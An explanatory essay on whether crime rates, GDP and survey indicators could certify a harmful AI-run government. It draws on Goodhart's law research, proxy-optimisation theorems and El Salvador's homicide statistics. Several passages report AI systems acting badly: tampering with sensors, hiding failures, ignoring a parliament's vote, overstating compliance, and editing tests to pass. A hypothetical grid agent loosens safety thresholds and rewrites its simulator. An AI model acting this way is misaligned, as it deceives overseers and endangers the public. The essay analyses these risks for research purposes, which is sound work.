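# Could Aggregate Social Indicators Certify an AI-Run Order That Is Quietly Catastrophic?

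## What would it mean for indicators to certify an AI-run order?

Governments, investors and newspapers judge how a country is doing largely by aggregate indicators, which are single numbers that summarise a whole population, such as a crime rate, gross domestic product (GDP), annual carbon emissions, or average life satisfaction in a survey. As AI systems take over more of the work of government, these numbers are the obvious place to look for signs of whether this is working. Several researchers on AI risk have argued that the numbers could all look good even if something had gone badly wrong.

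A hypothetical country of ten million people has let AI systems run its police, courts, tax office and welfare agency for ten years. Recorded crime has fallen by a third, GDP grows at 5 per cent a year, emissions keep dropping, and mean life satisfaction has risen from 7.0 to 7.1 on a ten-point scale. Over the same period, a fraud-detection system has cut 50,000 people off from income support, mostly in error and without a hearing. A few thousand others are in detention because a model predicted that they would commit crimes. Parliament still meets, but when it voted to restore the hearings, the welfare agency's software carried on as before, and no minister could find out how to change it. All the favourable figures can be accurate while these abuses continue.

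Such a country is an AI-run order, a society in which AI systems make most government decisions, whoever holds formal authority. It has also suffered a quiet catastrophe, meaning grave and lasting harm, such as mass rights violations or a permanent loss of human influence, without visible breakdown. To certify an order is to treat good indicator values as sufficient grounds for judging that it is not catastrophic. This is a strong claim. Someone can deny that GDP growth is sufficient grounds for that judgment and still think that a collapse in GDP would be an excellent reason for alarm, and want statisticians to keep publishing it.

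The imagined country suffers from two harms that have to be measured differently. The people who lost their benefits or their liberty are identifiable, so an investigator could in principle count them, interview them and check whether the decisions were lawful. The loss of influence has no particular victims, because every citizen has lost the ability to change what the government does. They might all be housed, fed and content, so a survey of their circumstances would not reveal the loss. An investigator would have to test institutions, for instance by checking whether a vote or a court ruling still changes what the agencies do. Either harm can occur alone. A government that answers fully to its voters can persecute a minority, and an AI administration could respect every individual right for a generation while no human could redirect it, though people would then have no remedy if it stopped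 respecting those rights.

### How much governments had delegated by late 2026

No AI-run order existed in late 2026. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey of mostly wealthy countries whose answers largely describe 2023 and 2024, found that 35 of 36 member states used AI somewhere in government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 to support policymaking. Eleven audited systems after deployment, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. The United States, which did not take part, listed 3,611 federal uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reported that most were still pilots or not yet in operation, though Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*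 counts 215 "high-impact" uses declared by the Department of Veterans Affairs alone. The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further, with a target of moving half of government sectors, services and processes to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within two years, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* in November 2026. The officials in the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, see a general shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act, and think governance is lagging. Actual use may also exceed what governments declare. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) argues that official disclosures capture formal adoption better than daily practice, and found statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing in four of the ten government-related sources it examined.

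### Getting what one measures

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described how a society could slide into a quiet catastrophe with its figures improving all the way. Part I of the essay starts from an example. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep whichever works. To help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error is no use, because no quick measurement tells success from failure. *What failure looks like* gives a list of goals that pair off in this way, one easy to measure and one hard:

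| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing a feeling of uncertainty | Increasing knowledge about the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

Three of the entries on the left are close to being official statistics. Machine learning widens the gap between the columns, on this account, because it lets an organisation search a vast number of strategies for whatever moves the number. People will try to harness that power by constructing proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something valued but hard to measure. For a while they will notice when a proxy goes wrong and mend it. Eventually the mending becomes too complicated for human reasoning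 and passes to systems that themselves learned by trial and error, against some other easily measured goal. (Goodhart's law is the usual name for a measure's tendency to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.)

In the essay's law-enforcement example, an automated police force must reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. It can do this partly by preventing crime, but Christiano expects the improvement to come eventually from "hiding information about law enforcement failures, suppressing complaints", and coercing and manipulating citizens. Both measures improve throughout, and you can't tell from the complaints data whether people have nothing to complain about or have learned that complaining is dangerous.

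The same reasoning applies to the economy. Christiano supposes that some states may really slow down, and that they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals that the whole system is optimising. An outsider who uses GDP to check on such a system is relying on a number that the system has been working to raise, and countries that hold back look worse on the same number. The statistics need not be false. People really do get richer for a while, which is why Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

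This is a forecast told as a story, without data, and it assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. It also says little about why the slide should be permanent. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five mechanisms: competition between institutions that each gain in the short run, regulatory capture, real ambiguity about whether things are going well, dependence on the systems, and eventually opposition from the systems themselves. The ambiguity matters most for social indicators. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the essay that clear, easily defined metrics will mostly be rising, because those are the ones that people can turn into objectives. Clarke's historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made Māori better off at first,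 and an index of that trade would presumably have looked healthy in the early years, but manipulation, confiscation and war came later.

Shah also objected that, given a choice between lower crime with a biased algorithm and higher crime with only human bias, it is not obvious that people would choose the second on reflection. Clarke accepted this but added that the comparison should include the risk of the algorithm becoming entrenched. Shah's objection is fair, and it limits what Part I can establish. An AI-run order that optimises proxies might still treat people better than the previous government did, though a falling crime rate would not be enough to show whether it did.

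### Why institutions served people in the first place

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger without assuming that individual AI systems pursue the wrong goals. It argues that institutions treat people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions have needed people. States needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and people can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens, and the paper cites them as evidence that governments grow more autonomous when this dependence weakens.

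AI could remove a state's need for its citizens' work and cooperation. If AI systems produce most of the output, tax revenue comes from the profits they generate. If they do the policing, no human officers can refuse orders. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry automates to save money or to keep up with a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services while its citizens became steadily less able to influence it. They also think strong economic growth could mask the shift of power away from people.

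Their argument also suggests why the old indicators used to be informative. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so a large GDP meant that many people were trained, fit for work and willing enough to do it. An economy that ran on AI labour could reach the same GDP without such workers, and the historical association between output and decent treatment would then be a poor guide to what came next.

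The evidence here is weaker than the reasoning. No state, not even a rentier state, has ever done without human soldiers and clerks, so the decisive case has not occurred. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the importance of states' dependence on people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a state without it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that such a transition would stay quiet. Jedlička objects that in the gradual scenarios each loss of influence makes the next one easier and nothing counteracts it, whereas real populations interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have struck for rules on AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United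 States should follow separate paths instead of sliding together into one "global and permanent" disempowerment.

If Jedlička is right, many developing catastrophes would provoke strikes and riots, which is a reason to think quiet catastrophe less likely. This does little for certification, because the warning would come from the unrest and not from the crime rate or GDP. It also depends on people still being able to organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to predict unrest and shut it down early, though Jedlička thinks they barely argue for this. Jedlička also concedes that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest erupted, seemingly out of nowhere. The indicators could look fine during that period, and anyone who relied on them to certify the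 order would be wrong.

### Four ways an indicator can miss the harm

The good figures in the imagined country could coexist with its victims for several quite different reasons.

One way an indicator can miss a harm is that its definition or sample never included it. Household surveys leave out people in preventive detention, who do not live in households, so their answers never enter the national mean. The loss of influence is omitted even more thoroughly, because crime rates, GDP series and emissions inventories have never measured whether a vote in parliament changed anything.

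Dilution is a matter of arithmetic. The statistic does count the harm, but the average hardly moves because few people bear it. Suppose that the survey reaches all 50,000 people who lost their income support, that they have fallen from 7 to 2 on the life-satisfaction scale, and that everyone else has risen from 7.0 to 7.1. The 50,000 make up 0.5 per cent of the population, so the new mean is

$$0.995 \times 7.1 + 0.005 \times 2 \approx 7.07,$$

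which rounds to 7.1. Their fall of five points takes only 0.025 off the national figure, and a slight improvement for everybody else more than covers it.

Falsification means the published number is untrue. Clarke mentions CompStat, the New York police department's system for managing precincts by their crime statistics, where tampering eventually came to light. Clarke worries that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch, because human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection and machine-learning systems are not. Shah partly disagreed, arguing that a trained network is easier to examine than the brain of the official it replaces, but that a single system replacing a whole department might well be more opaque than the department was.

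Displacement occurs when pressure to improve a measured outcome moves the harm to where it isn't measured. For example, an administration ordered to reduce the prison population can send thousands of prisoners home under permanent house arrest. The reported prison population falls, and the figure is accurate. The statisticians' definition of a prisoner left out house arrest, which was sensible when hardly anyone was under it. The omission became important only because someone set a target for the prison population.

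## Why can a good score stop being evidence once it is a target?

Suppose that of 1,000 possible AI-run orders, 100 are catastrophic and 900 are sound, and that 90 per cent of the sound orders and 10 per cent of the catastrophic ones score well on an aggregate indicator such as the recorded crime rate. Then 810 sound orders and 10 catastrophic ones score well. Someone who knows only that an order has scored well should put the chance of catastrophe at 10 in 820, or about 1.2 per cent, down from 10 per cent before seeing the score. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but they are enough to work out what would make a good score worthless.

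Suppose that low recorded crime becomes a target, and that the systems in charge get very good at hitting it. If 90 of the 100 catastrophic orders now score well, a good score comes from a catastrophic order in 90 cases out of 900, which is 10 per cent again. If 99 of them do, it is 99 out of 909, or about 10.9 per cent. Write $p$ for the initial chance of catastrophe, $a$ for the share of catastrophic orders that score well and $b$ for the share of sound ones. Then

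$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{good score}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

For a given $p$, only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. The score can lose its value as evidence even if sound orders do no worse on it and the published figures are all true.

| Catastrophic orders that score well | Chance of catastrophe after a good score | Chance of catastrophe after a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
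| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 1.1% |

The last column matters to anyone who has given up on using a low crime rate to certify an order but still hopes to use a high one as an alarm. A bad score is alarming before the optimisation, but afterwards it is uninformative or even mildly reassuring, because nearly every catastrophic order has made its scores look good.

Adding more indicators helps most when they go wrong independently. If four indicators each had the first row's properties and went wrong independently, four good scores would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 1 in 59,000, but that figure depends almost entirely on the independence. If one administration is trying to improve crime, GDP, emissions and life satisfaction together, a catastrophic order that looks good on one will probably look good on all four, so the fourth good score adds little to the first.

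The calculation also holds the initial 10 per cent fixed, but pressure to meet a target could make some sound orders catastrophic, as well as improving the scores of orders that were catastrophic anyway.

### How the link between measure and goal breaks

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned, in work on monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had grouped under his name. The government examples below are hypothetical.

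In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest scorer partly selects for error. If a ministry tests 500 policing algorithms in 500 districts and adopts the one with the lowest recorded crime, the winner is probably both good and lucky, and crime will be higher nationwide than the trial suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest kind to handle because a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it. Even without that adjustment, selecting on a noisy measure can beat choosing at random, as it does for a basketball coach who drafts on height alone.

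*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. High GDP became associated with decent treatment in economies that ran on human labour, and that association could fail once AI does the work. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simpler example, in which an instrument may read systematically too low in winds faster than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as scarier than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as a system gets more powerful.

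*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in the chain of causes connecting the goal to the measure. A burglary enters the statistics only if the victim reports it and an officer records it. If an administration closes police stations, fewer victims report burglaries, so recorded burglary falls even though actual burglary doesn't. In the crudest version, the administration sets the figure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. This can happen even when nobody misunderstands the system, just as a planner with a perfect model of the wind will still slow it by building enough windmills.

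*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. If the treasury funds regions according to mean life satisfaction, the system that runs a region might schedule the survey for the week after benefit payments arrive. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case to Campbell's law, which was originally about social indicators: the more people use one for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". They also describe a subtler version in which the second party corrupts nothing after the fact. Suppose a regional system has the goal of getting a bigger surveillance budget, and arranges for the regions with the most surveillance to be those where survey error inflates the score. Even if surveillance and life satisfaction are unrelated across the country, when the treasury picks the best-scoring regions as models for everyone else, it also picks heavy surveillance.

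Regressional error alone would be unlikely to raise the share of high-scoring catastrophes from 10 per cent to 90. Causal and adversarial error could, because they involve efforts to raise the score itself, which a catastrophic order can make as easily as a sound one.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad things can get when an AI system optimizes a proxy. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and people's utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint $C(s) \le 0$. Because $C$ also increases with every attribute, raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the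 system changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and yield at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any utility level, however low, there is a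 floor deep enough that optimisation eventually takes utility down to that level or below it. The result does not depend on the system's algorithm. One set of sufficient conditions is close to ordinary diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes.

A version with two attributes comes from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth called them happiness and beauty. Here, let $x$ be safety from crime, which the state measures, and $y$ protection from wrongful treatment by the state, which it doesn't. Utility is $x + y$, the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the country starts at $x = y = 3$ with some resources unused. The best attainable state is $x = y \approx 3.32$, with utility 6.64. A system that maximises $x$ alone could take this path:

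| Stage | Safety $x$ (measured) | Protection $y$ (unmeasured) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| First trade-off | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Further trade-off | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End, if the floor for $y$ is 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, if the floor for $y$ is −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Safety improves at every step. Utility also improves at first, so an early evaluation would find that the policy works. By the end, the system is giving up ten units of protection for a 0.07 gain in safety, because its objective rewards any gain in safety and does not include protection.

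Neth's first objection to the theorem is that whether maximising safety does harm depends almost entirely on how low $y$ can fall. If the country starts at $x = y = 2$ and $y$ can't fall below 0, maximising safety raises utility from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off than if the state had done nothing. So compactness alone doesn't show that optimising a proxy makes things worse. Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad life can get.

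Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, is easier to apply to a real country. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Where this holds, optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they started. The condition is plausible for protection against arbitrary detention, because most countries have some and it is hard to think of a crime rate low enough to make up for having none. Neth notes that this result concerns the long run, and the model does not specify how soon the decline would come.

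Including every valued attribute in the objective does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that cares about everything people care about but may weigh the items differently. It will reach an efficient state, where no attribute could improve without another getting worse. But if people rate even one such state very low, some choice of wrong weights will lead the system to it. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. A second result, about testing, is that in a continuous world the system's objective, a proxy for human values, can match those values as closely as you like, in as large a share of cases as you like short of all of them, and still rank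 the worst state highest. Both results prove that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say the results don't show how often training would produce one, and they expect most natural proxies to be well behaved when the test is strict.

Another problem with GDP is that it measures output, which people value mostly for what it lets them do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a toy world with a valuable final goal and an intermediate state that leads to it. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the final goal's reward. Under that proxy, the best policy is to reach the intermediate state and stay there forever.

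Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy. They prove that this works, for small steps, if the proxy always tracks the attributes people currently care about most, and if the system destroys nothing without a purpose and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The system must also let them change its objective. Neth points out that choosing the right attributes at each step means measuring how much each one matters at that moment, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

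### When Goodhart effects stay mild

Optimising a proxy often works well, and several recent results explain when. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$, and study the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the highest-scoring options. The result depends on how often the error is enormous. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With an initial correlation of 0.99, by their rough formula, you could pick the best of some 50 billion options before there is much to worry about. If the error is heavy-tailed, such as one that follows a power law, picking anything more exclusive than the top 14 per cent can already backfire at the same initial correlation. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take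 a correlation of 0.99995.

"Backfire" covers several outcomes, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define separately:

- No Goodhart: the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the measure stops being informative among top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal gets stuck below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises.

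The benign case matters for certification because an order could keep improving even after its score stopped distinguishing it from other top-scoring orders. The loss of information and the harm are separate events, but the usual short form of Goodhart's law combines them.

There is some evidence that the problem is mild in current AI. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, and add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that training with this penalty can achieve arbitrarily high utility if the reward model's errors are light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The errors of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed,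 but they warn that those of future sources of reward may not be.

Nobody has measured the tails of the error distribution for social indicators under AI optimisation, so we have to reason from the type of error. The sampling error in a well-run household survey is close to normal, and optimising a measure with that kind of error does little harm. An administration that can edit the crime database, or decide who counts as a prisoner, can produce an error of any size. The error is also unlikely to be independent of the goal, because an administration that commits more abuses has more to hide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which very large errors become more likely as the true state gets worse. Optimising the measure then drives the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find strong Goodhart when the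 error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest.

Optimising less is the other way to keep the effects mild. In the experiments of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a rule for stopping early prevented the harm in every case, but sacrificed an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law": even a crude proxy can improve on the starting point if the system's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Without such a limit, they argue, a fixed objective that rewards outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe unless its designers supply a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. Their main theorem makes the harsh assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives the system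 no information about any other, although they extend the theorem to outcomes that come in clusters of equal value.

A government could adopt a rule of this kind informally, as Neth suggests, by pursuing a target until things start getting worse and then stopping. Neth assumes that people can tell overall whether things are getting better or worse, even if they can't measure it. In a quiet catastrophe, they may not be able to tell.

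### Would anyone notice the corruption?

There is some reason for optimism, because people have usually tried new optimising tools on everything, noticed where they give silly answers and stopped using them there. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving large optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. Nor did people give up on love or justice because a computer program couldn't represent them. Marklund and colleagues concede much of this for AI. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system finds a loophole in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers could typically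 fix the objective.

But Dantzig read the menu before anyone cooked it, and 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously absurd. An AI-run order acts on its solutions directly, and they may look sensible in the figures. No earlier optimising tool has run most of a government. Dantzig's case does suggest that many early failures will be obvious and get fixed. The failures that remain will tend to be ones no one could see, so a long run of successful repairs is weaker evidence than it seems.

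Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, pressed Paul Christiano on this point in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Christiano had said that people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for example by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. Shulman replied by quoting Christiano's own earlier argument that a system whose real aim is to make the sensors show good things can either improve the world or take control of the sensors, and that the second may be much easier. The system could even work with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensors on its behalf, which would be extremely hard to detect.

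Christiano replied that most plausible routes to corrupted sensors pass through intermediate stages that show hints of corruption. A weaker AI system could recognise the hints, and training would then penalise the behaviour before it got far. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but "quite late". His median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that even if they didn't, they would avoid the most overt failures for a long time.

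This is a real argument against the 99 per cent row of the table. If corruption develops in steps and each step leaves traces, many catastrophic orders will be caught along the way. But somebody has to run the weaker detector and act on what it finds, and the trouble has to involve tampering. If nobody tampered and the indicators never captured the harm, looking for signs of tampering won't help. Christiano's own view was that when things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and that seeing the problem would mean engaging with facts too complicated for people to follow.

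Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation of users by click-maximising social media. If they have lost the power to undo things, they will go on to lose nearly all control. He allowed that some states might fall to their own AI systems while others don't. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and an open takeover.

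Social indicators couldn't certify an AI-run order even if Shulman is right and quiet catastrophes are short, leaving few for an indicator to miss at any one time. Many official statistics are annual and come out months late, so a year-long slide could be over before the first figures for it appeared. His argument also covers only the loss of human control, and a government can persecute a minority for decades while humans remain in control.

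People also disagree about whether anyone could detect tampering by looking inside the systems. Rohin Shah claimed that a trained network is easier to examine than an official's brain. In a comment under Clarke's essay, Ofer objected that it is easier to understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because you can question the editor and ask other editors what they think. Shah answered that AI systems will probably be trained to communicate in natural language and to behave in roughly human ways, and that large organisations will still need separate parts that people can inspect one at a time. Clarke was less sure that the parts would resemble human jobs, because institutions made of AI systems may work best in a quite different arrangement, and competition would push them towards it even if it were harder to follow.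 Shah agreed that his case for roughly present-day levels of transparency was "not a particularly strong argument".

Asking an AI system what it did is useful only if it answers honestly, and some training methods make honest answers less likely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers systems whose reward depends only on the text they produce, although users care about their conduct. It proves that if the same text can accompany better or worse conduct, such systems will, on average, claim to follow instructions more often than they follow them. The assumptions are strict, and the theorem does not apply when a developer checks conduct as well as text. But checking gets harder as systems gain tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that each new combination of tools adds ways for work to be good or bad, while evaluators add tests roughly one tool at a time,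 so the share of conduct they evaluate shrinks towards zero.

The tests themselves can become a target. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests of their own code to score better on benchmarks. They then imagine an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The utility now has an excellent outage record and a clean series of safety tests, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is much higher.

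## Would crime statistics reveal abuses by the authorities?

Crime rates mostly measure what private people do to one another. Police can falsify them, but even honestly reported rates leave out much of what a state does to its citizens.

### From an act to a statistic

An act counts toward a published crime rate only if the law defines it as a crime, someone reports it, the police record it, and the authorities publish a category that includes it.

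Legal definitions keep the most abuses out of crime statistics. Our World in Data uses the UN definition of intentional homicide, which covers only unlawful killings by someone who meant to kill or seriously injure. If a police officer shoots a suspect dead and an inquiry finds the shooting lawful, the death does not count as a homicide. A government may also be able to lock someone in a room for a year legally under an emergency decree, although a private citizen who did so would be committing a crime. In the imagined country of ten million, detaining a few thousand people on a model's prediction adds nothing to recorded crime if the law permits it. It may even lower the figure, because some of those detained would have committed crimes.

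Abuses by the authorities are also harder to report than ordinary crimes. A burglary victim can call the police, but someone the police have beaten may have to complain to the same police, and a prisoner without access to a lawyer or family can't complain to anyone. When a report is made, an officer has to decide how to classify it. A death in a cell from an untreated illness is recorded as natural, and a man taken away by soldiers at night is recorded as missing until his body is found. Both entries may be honest readings of the evidence. Finally, a ministry may exclude police shootings from its published homicide total and explain this in a footnote that few people read.

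Giving these steps to AI systems would not solve the problem, because a system that classified every death exactly as the law directs would leave out the state's lawful killings more consistently than human clerks do.

### The fall in El Salvador's homicides

El Salvador is governed by humans, but it is the clearest recent case of an exceptionally good crime figure alongside mass abuses. For decades, gangs controlled much of the country and extorted its residents. After they killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the legislature declared a state of exception that suspended several constitutional rights and let security forces make arrests without a warrant. Legislators extended it for the 55th time in September 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026).

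The official figures below come from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*, except the 2025 figures, which come from The Tico Times' *El Salvador reports record low homicide numbers due to gang crackdown* (2026).

| Year | Homicides | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103.0 |
| 2018 | 3,346 | 50.4 |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 496 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 |
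| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |

By mid-2026 the official homicide rate was 0.90 (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History*, 2026). The police counted 286 days without a homicide between January and 1 December (Diario La Página, *El Salvador mantiene la tendencia de jornadas con cero homicidios durante 2026*, 2026), although the article's monthly figures add up to 284.

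Most of the fall since 2015 came before the crackdown. *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the crackdown's own effect by comparing El Salvador with a "synthetic" version, a weighted average of Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico whose homicide rate had roughly matched the real one since 2019. Within one quarter, the real rate dropped from 5.2 to 1.0 per 100,000 while the synthetic one stayed at about 5, which implies a reduction of roughly 80 per cent. A comparison with Honduras alone gave 48 per cent, or about 38 per cent if the logarithmic estimate is converted exactly. The paper attributes about half of that reduction to mass detention.

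Both estimates rely on police counts of homicides. For other crimes, Santos and colleagues used a household survey, which does not depend on police records. The share of households reporting a street robbery in the previous twelve months fell from 2.75 to 2.17 per cent, and they estimate from a statistical model that the crackdown reduced this share by 29 per cent. Assault, larceny and vehicle theft showed no measurable change. The robbery result makes it hard to argue that the police invented the improvement.

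The homicide rate was also an unreliable guide before the crackdown. By 2021 it had fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak, but the gangs still ran many neighbourhoods. US indictments described in Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* allege that officials of President Nayib Bukele had been negotiating with leaders of the MS-13 gang since 2019, offering looser prison conditions and early releases in return for political support and fewer homicides. If so, the government and the gang were both deliberately keeping the homicide rate down.

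### What the Salvadoran count leaves out

Since 2019, El Salvador's official homicide total has excluded alleged gang members who died in confrontations with the security forces and murder victims found in mass graves. A day can therefore be recorded as having no homicides even if police shot an alleged gang member dead. El Salvador Info's *Safest month in El Salvador* puts the deaths in confrontations at 120 in 2022 and 38 in 2023. Including them would raise the 2022 total by about a quarter. *Discrepancy persists in El Salvador's violent death toll since 2022* (El Salvador Now, 2025) reports an analysis by the newspaper La Prensa Gráfica, which found that the count also leaves out violent deaths in prison under the state of exception.

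The largest correction comes from *The Problem With El Salvador's Crime Numbers* (Giles, 2024), which puts the true number of homicides in 2023 at 288, nearly twice the official 154 but only a quarter of the official total for 2021. If the 38 deaths in confrontations were added back to the official count, the 2023 rate would be 3.0 per 100,000, which El Salvador Info's *Central America homicide rate* calls the lowest in Latin America. El Salvador would still have looked like a success with either correction.

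Prison figures show far more of the harm. The authorities have arrested more than 93,000 people under the state of exception, and prosecutors recently admitted that almost 90 per cent of them are in jail without having stood trial, according to CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026). Human Rights Watch estimated the prison population at 118,000 in late 2025, or 1.9 per cent of all Salvadorans. Amnesty International's *"Security" Without Rights* (2026) reports that about 3.3 per cent of men were already in prison at the end of 2024, and that the country had the highest incarceration rate in the world. Human Rights Watch found that police arrested many people because of their appearance, a tattoo or an uncorroborated phone call, or to meet arrest quotas. Bukele has acknowledged that at least 8,000 detainees were innocent.

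Human rights groups have had to count the deaths in custody. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, had counted 584 by November 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). El Salvador Now's *Legal Humanitarian Aid records 530 deaths under the state of exception* (2026) explains that the group's count itself omits convicted gang members. Another group, Cristosal, had documented 454 deaths, 87 of them with signs of violence. Nobody has established how many of the deaths were killings, and they span more than four years, but those 87 alone outnumber the official homicide total for 2025.

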